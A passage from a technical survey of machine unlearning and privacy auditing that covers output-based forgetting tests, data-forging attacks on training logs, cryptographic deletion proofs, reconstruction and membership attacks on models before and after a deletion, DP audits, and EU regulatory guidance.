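1. On new phrasings, the forgotten facts must not be significantly easier for the model to predict than similar facts it never learned.
2. The model's loss on the facts it should keep must be at most 0.5 nats.
3. If the developer teaches the model the forgotten facts again, its predictions on other text must return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's.

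The retrained models passed all three tests in only 1 of 45 cases. The thresholds were too strict, since even the original models, which had learned the facts to be kept, passed the second test in only 4 cases.

Yang and Yeung then set the thresholds by how much separate retraining runs differ from one another. The new version certified 38 of 820 unlearned models, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of these, 29 were Qwen models, which had the loosest threshold because their retraining runs varied most. Only four models passed when the tightest threshold was applied to every model. The new thresholds also come from the retrained models, so this version doesn't solve the original problem.

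The first test worked well by itself, rejecting the original model in all 45 cases of a separate check and accepting the retrained one in 44. Testing on new phrasings is essential. For unlearned models that seemed close to the retrained one on the phrasings used in training, surprisal on new phrasings was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

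Even so, a dishonest developer could pass these tests. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the original model's scores for the tokens in the answers it was supposed to forget. The model kept its knowledge but still passed every output test in 12 of 45 cases. A tester who could fine-tune the model would probably notice, because it would relearn the facts almost at once, but a tester who can only send prompts can't run this check.

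Tests on outputs also have a theoretical limit, because the right verdict depends on what the retained data imply. Suppose two models give the same test results, but the retained data imply the forgotten fact for only one of them. A retrained model would produce the fact only in that case, so no rule based on the test results can be right in both. In TOFU, the dataset about invented authors, a retrained model can partly predict the deleted answers from the style of the others. Its surprisal on them is about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with 8 for new questions. The first test used facts never learned as its standard, which no unlearned model could match, so it rejected them all.

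### Why the weights can't prove deletion either

Even with full access to the weights, an outsider can't establish that the developer deleted a record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can produce the same model with or without that record. A training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. If a step used records with gradients 1 and 5, the developer can replace them in the training log with records whose gradients are 2 and 4. The average is still 3, so the step produces the same weights, but the original records no longer appear in the log.

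*Forging* defeats a natural form of proof, in which the developer gives an auditor a log of saved weights and batches, and the auditor repeats each step to check that it leads to the next saved weights. The auditor has to allow a small error because different hardware rounds numbers differently. To forge a log, the developer searches for substitute batches that reproduce the saved weights within that error, without retraining.

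Large batches make forgery easier because their average gradients vary less. Thudi and colleagues prove that if the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data, almost any dataset can be enlarged into one that a completely different dataset could forge. On a small classifier of handwritten digits with batches of 1,000, their substitute batches gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by about a millionth. At the learning rate they used, a record whose gradient has length 1 contributes 10 millionths to each step, so an auditor would need a tolerance of less than a tenth of one record's effect to detect the substitution.

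*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that an auditor can detect existing forgeries, because they don't match the gradients closely enough to pass as rounding error. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that records that could replace another in a single step are rare, but it doesn't rule out attacks that spread the correction over several steps. Bit-for-bit replay, which X achieved for short runs on one processor, would leave no tolerance to exploit. These results make forging harder but don't prove that a determined developer will fail.

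Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. Certified unlearning already defines it this way, since ε and δ describe the possible results of a procedure rather than a single finished model. However, a certificate gives outsiders no evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptography can supply that evidence. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol in which a company publishes hashes, or short fingerprints, of its model, its training records and a list of deleted records. After a deletion request, the company adds the record to the deleted list, updates the model by an agreed procedure and publishes new hashes. It also publishes a cryptographic proof that this procedure led from the old hashes to the new ones. Users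 can check the proof without seeing the data. Each later training update needs a proof that it adds no record on the deleted list, so the company can't secretly put the record back.

The proofs take a lot of computation. These are the times for models trained on 100 records with 10 features each:

| What the company proves | Time to prove | Time for a user to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4.5 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
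| Retraining it after 10 deletions | 5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Raising its loss on the 10 deleted records | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Training a network with four hidden neurons | 24 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

The deletion method in the third row is the quickest to prove, but it does not guarantee that the model forgets anything. A cryptographic proof shows only that the agreed computation ran, so the procedure needs a separate certificate of forgetting. The protocol also treats the same text under another user's name as a new record. Eisenhofer and colleagues exclude this case because an honest user might happen to submit the same text.

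Later work extends these proofs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known forging attacks, *ZK-APEX* (2025) covers approximate unlearning of personalised models, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes more efficient proofs of training for large language models.

### Audit scores from the provider

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes evidence that needs far less computation. For each text, the provider measures how much less likely the text is under the unlearned model than under the original. The audit score is the probability that this gap is larger for a randomly chosen deleted text than for a retained one. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If the score is too low, the provider fine-tunes the unlearned model until the gap reaches about 6 nats per token on the deleted texts and stays near zero on the others.

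Outsiders could use a gap this large to work out which texts somebody had asked to delete. The provider therefore keeps the unlearned model private and uses it as a filter. The original model drafts each answer. The program rejects drafts with a large gap and tries again without the words it has already rejected.

In tests on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 10% of the data deleted, the average audit score over eleven unlearning methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997. The score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. On a set of news articles, the audit score rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.569 to 0.380. It fell because the deleted and retained articles overlapped so much that the filter also blocked legitimate answers.

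The audit score isn't evidence of deletion in the sense of matching a retrained model. The original model still generates every answer, and it keeps everything it learned from the deleted texts. A provider could also get a high score by lowering the probabilities of the deleted answers, as in Yang and Yeung's attack. But exact retraining could get a low score if the retained data contained copies of the deleted texts, because the retrained model would still assign them high probability.

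The provider also calculates the score itself, from two models that outsiders can't inspect, so a user has to trust the result. Publishing the models would let outsiders check the score, but Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights might use the enlarged gap to extract the texts that people had asked to delete.

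## Which attackers do these guarantees cover?

Even ordinary deletion can expose the records people asked to delete. A certificate of unlearning covers only the new model, but someone may have saved the old model or its answers. Several proofs also assume that people don't study the model before choosing their deletion requests, but they may.

### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests an attacker who can query a classifier before and after a deletion and compare the probabilities the two versions give for a record. To learn how deletion changes these probabilities, the attacker trains similar models on their own data, removes records one at a time, and trains a second classifier on the resulting pairs of outputs.

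In these tests, the developer retrained from scratch, so the deleted record had no influence on the new model. The table gives the attack's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random deleted record above a random record that was never in the data. An attack that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model and data | Attack on the original model alone | Attack on both models |
|---|---|---|
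| Decision tree, incomes | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Instagram data from New York | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet (a deep network), CIFAR-10 images | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the original model revealed almost nothing about who was in the data, but the deletion exposed the people whose records were removed. The last row shows that this doesn't happen with every model. Deleting several records together also reduces the exposure, because each one partly hides the others. For logistic regression, deleting ten records at once (0.2% of the data) lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

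An attacker with the weights of both models can sometimes recover the whole record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, start from ridge regression, where the weights before and after the deletion, β⁺ and β⁻, satisfy

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α · x.

Here x lists the deleted record's features, α is a single number, and C is a matrix that depends on the training data. The attacker estimates C from public data about similar people. They don't need to know α, because every record has a constant feature of 1 for the model's intercept. Suppose the left-hand side comes to 0.02 for the constant, 0.8 for age and 0.06 for number of children. Dividing by 0.02 gives an age of 40 and three children.

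On US census data from three states, this attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly. The models explained only 28% to 31% of the variation in incomes, and ordinary membership inference on such models did little better than guessing.

The attack extends to a linear head on a frozen network, the setting in which certified deletion works best. The attacker first recovers the network's features for the deleted record, then searches for an input that produces them. Bertran and colleagues tested this with random features of images and tabular data, not with a language model, so it is unclear how often the attack would recover a text. When several people's records are deleted at once, the attacker can calculate only a weighted sum of them.

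Neither attack contradicts a certificate of unlearning, and the noise that certified methods add may not do much to prevent these attacks. Guo and colleagues draw noise before training and keep it through the deletion, so it cancels when an attacker subtracts the model after deletion from the model before. Sekhari and colleagues draw fresh noise at deletion, but only enough to hide the small error left by their Newton step. Ignoring constants, with a million records and 10,000 weights, that noise is about 10,000 times smaller than the deleted record's effect on the weights.

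DP does cover this attacker. If the developer trains both models with DP and independent noise, the new model contains nothing about the deleted record, so the pair reveals no more about that record than the old model did. But privacy weakens for the people who stay, because their records are in both models and the ε values add up. If the developer trains the original model at ε = 1 and retrains at ε = 1 after each of ten deletions, a retained record's total ε could reach 11.

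### Weights that people have already downloaded

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If the developer publishes a new version after a deletion, everyone who kept the old one has the pair of models they need for these attacks. Only protection that the developer built in before the first release, such as DP, still applies.

Collecting deletion requests before the release doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) imagine a developer who lets the public query a preliminary model. Bob finds that it doesn't repeat his personal information, so he doesn't request deletion. The developer then deletes other people's records and publishes the weights, and the final model does repeat Bob's information. The example is hypothetical, but they cite experiments in which removing the records most exposed to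 membership inference made other records more exposed.

### Deletion requests chosen after seeing the model

People often ask for their data to be deleted because of what a model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such requests can break guarantees that are otherwise exact. SISA, which splits the training data into random shards and retrains only the affected ones, matches full retraining exactly if the requests don't depend on how the data were split. But a published model can reveal the split, so requests made in response to the model may depend on it.

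Their counterexample uses a model that memorises its training records and gives a dummy answer to everything else. Suppose there are 300 different records with one duplicate each, and SISA splits them at random into three shards and takes a majority vote. The vote is right whenever a record and its duplicate fall into different shards, which happens for about 200 pairs. An attacker asks for the deletion of every record that the system classifies correctly. In each of the remaining 100 pairs, both copies are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining would split the remaining data at random again and get about 67 of the 100 pairs right. The chance that it would get all of them wrong is about 1 in 10^48, so no useful ε can bound the difference.

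They also attacked SISA when it was used to train ordinary image classifiers. A network tends to assign higher confidence to its predictions on images it trained on, so the attacker can guess which shard holds each image and then request deletions from half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more often than expected by chance.

Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee by applying DP to the random choices made during training, not to the data. If the published answers reveal little about the split, deletion requests can't depend on it much, and the original proof still works with slightly weaker parameters. The service adds noise to every vote and retrains completely when its privacy budget runs out. With a total ε of 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.01 per answer, their formula allows only 27 answers, or 27 tokens from a language model. With 20 shards,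 that much noise would also make each vote almost random. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings. In their experiments, far less noise than the theorem requires stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only modestly.

Some other methods don't need this repair. Deterministic methods have no random choices to exploit, and Sekhari and colleagues draw their noise only after the request arrives. Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning is also safe because it draws new noise for each request and its certificate covers any starting model. Bit-for-bit replay, however, reuses the original random seeds, so an attacker could in principle choose requests that exploit them. For adaptive requests, *Forget Unlearning* (2022) has a stricter definition than Gupta and colleagues. It bounds the difference from the reference in both directions,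 whereas they bound only how much more likely an outcome can become than under retraining.

Deletion requests can also damage a model without breaking any certificate. Researchers usually test deletion on random records, but Cianfarani and Cohen describe a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their novels together. They prove that, in a simple learning problem, people who coordinate or who watch the model's updates can lower its accuracy more than people who do neither. In their image-classification experiments, deleting the most valuable records did clearly more harm than deleting random ones.

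### Attackers who see only what the system still stores

The usual definitions protect the deleted records even from an attacker who has all the retained data. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider this attacker unrealistic, because nobody can steal data that a company has already discarded. In their definition, the attacker sees only what the system stores after the deletion, including the model and any saved records. The reference process may then train on S′, a subset of the original data S that doesn't depend on who later asks for deletion. For every set of deletions U, what the system stores must be (ε, δ)-close to what it would store after training on S′ without U.

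Suppose a company picks 1,000 of a million records at random, trains a model on those and discards the rest. When one of the 1,000 people leaves, the company retrains on the other 999. This is exact unlearning under Lu and colleagues' definition, but not under the usual one, because retraining from scratch would pick a new 1,000. The company doesn't need to delete anything for the other 999,000 people, since the model never used their records.

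Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning of linear classifiers, as usually defined, requires keeping the entire dataset. Their algorithm keeps only the records it needed while learning, and these make up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. Their definition of unlearning is also stricter than the usual one in one respect, because it covers everything in the system's memory and not just the published model.

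Lu and colleagues argue that the stored part of the retained data can't reveal more about the deleted records than all of the retained data would. This is true if the company chose the stored part at random, but their proof leaves out what the choice itself can reveal. For example, a classifier might store only the records closest to the boundary between "healthy" and "ill", one from each class. If one of these two people has their record deleted and only the "healthy" record remains, an intruder learns that the person who left was ill. The full retained data, with many records of both kinds, might have revealed nothing about that person.

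The definition also assumes that people choose their requests without regard to the algorithm's random choices, so it doesn't cover the attackers whom Gupta and colleagues describe. It offers little for a large language model anyway, because nobody knows a small subset of the training text that would produce the same model, and an attacker can download much of the original text from the web again.

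### One person in many records

Most of these guarantees protect a single record, but an attacker may want to learn about a person who appears in many. Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by planting email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. The table shows the lowest tested number of copies at which an attacker who knew the preceding text could extract at least half of the planted items.

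| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient clipping only | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Deleting one of 50 copies of an address therefore does almost nothing to protect the person it belongs to, even with a perfect certificate. The developer has to find every copy and include it in the forget set. Finding copies is easy when the texts are identical but much harder for paraphrases, translations and quotations, which Noor and colleagues didn't test.

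VaultGemma memorised fewer secrets than the other models, but the guarantee from its private pretraining doesn't cover data that it sees later. It may have memorised fewer because it also learned the ordinary fine-tuning tasks less well than the others.

A developer who knows which data belong to whom can instead treat everything from one person as a single record and clip that person's total contribution. Nobody has this information for text from the web, and a page may concern several people who didn't write it.

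### Are the proofs loose or the attacks weak?

Proved values of ε are often much higher than the values that attacks demonstrate. To measure the difference, auditors train many models with a planted example, called a canary, and many without it, then try to tell the two groups apart. If an attack detects the canary in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others, then ε must be at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

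Earlier audits of DP-SGD came within about 30% of the proved ε, some of them with attackers who could dictate the gradient that the canary contributes. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, consider a more realistic attacker, who can plant a training example but sees only the final model. They trained small networks with a proved ε of 10 and measured these lower limits:

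| Planted example | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data (ClipBKD) | 3.46 | 2.93 |

These figures rely on two statistical shortcuts that can overstate leakage. When Modi and colleagues dropped the shortcuts and used separate models to choose and test each attack, none of the values in the table exceeded 0.55. But strict tests can't detect a high ε with so few models. With 200 models on each side, even an attack that never made a mistake could prove an ε of only about 4.2. Proving an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 models on each side, which is impractical for a large language model.

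Modi and colleagues also show that an audit can easily give a reassuring result. They changed DP-SGD to drop the most unusual examples in each class during training. The proved ε stayed at 10 and accuracy usually fell by less than 1.5 points, but the measured ε dropped to zero or close to it in most tests. An attacker who knew the filter's settings and controlled the gradients of many canaries could exploit the filter to raise the measured ε for the whole group of canaries from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this with ordinary training examples, and they leave open whether the filter improves privacy or existing audits fail to detect the leakage.

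Results on language models also depend heavily on the attack. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B and compared two membership attacks. In RMIA, one of the strongest, the attacker trains a second model on similar data to use as a reference. The simpler attack uses the original Pythia 1B, before fine-tuning, as its reference. The figures are AUCs averaged over four ways of fine-tuning.

| Attack and fine-tuning text | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
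|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, text similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| RMIA, different text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Simpler attack, similar text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Simpler attack, different text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

RMIA's results suggest that models trained at ε = 8 still leak membership, whereas a developer who ran only the simpler attack would conclude that it is almost completely hidden. RMIA's results need caution, however. At ε = 0.1 and a small δ, the definition of DP limits the expected AUC to about 0.525, yet Marek and colleagues report values of up to 0.80 for individual combinations of dataset and method. Something other than membership must have raised these scores, such as a difference between the two sets of text, chance variation between training runs or an error in the private training. The same problem may have inflated the results at ε = 8.

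Attacks on pretraining data work less well than attacks on fine-tuning data, partly because the model sees each text only a few times among trillions of tokens. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues pretrained language models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text and adapted a strong attack to them. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings, though a few texts can be much easier to detect than this average suggests.

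There is good evidence both that the proofs overstate the risk for typical records and that weak attacks understate it for unusual ones. Thudi and colleagues found that many records have a far lower per-instance ε than the standard bound, and most real attackers see only the finished model. But researchers keep finding more leakage with better canaries and attacks. So a low audit result can support a claim about ordinary text under known attacks, but it can't replace the proof for someone whose record is unusual or who needs protection from future attacks.

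### What European regulators ask

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and very unlikely that users would obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and the opinion sets no threshold for ε or for the success rate of an attack.

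This test is closer to a bound on extraction than to any definition of unlearning, because it concerns everyone in the training data, not just people who asked for their data to be deleted. For the same reason, PAC privacy's guarantee about a secret part of the pool doesn't meet it. A guarantee about outputs addresses only the queries. DP comes closest, but the law protects people rather than sequences, so the developer would still have to account for people who appear in many sequences.

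The Board also treats resistance to known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction, as relevant evidence, so a developer could present audits with or without a proof. The attacks tested have to suit how the developer releases the model. If old versions remain in circulation, testing only the newest version misses the attackers Chen and Bertran describe. Open weights need a larger margin of safety, because people can keep them until better attacks exist.

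In draft guidance from 2020, which Gupta and colleagues quote, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that a company might have to retrain or delete a model to comply with an erasure request. Whether a regulator would accept approximate unlearning instead may depend on the guarantee's parameters. Gupta and colleagues warn that companies could advertise deletion guarantees with parameters so large that the guarantees are meaningless, and they recommend publishing the exact values with every such claim.
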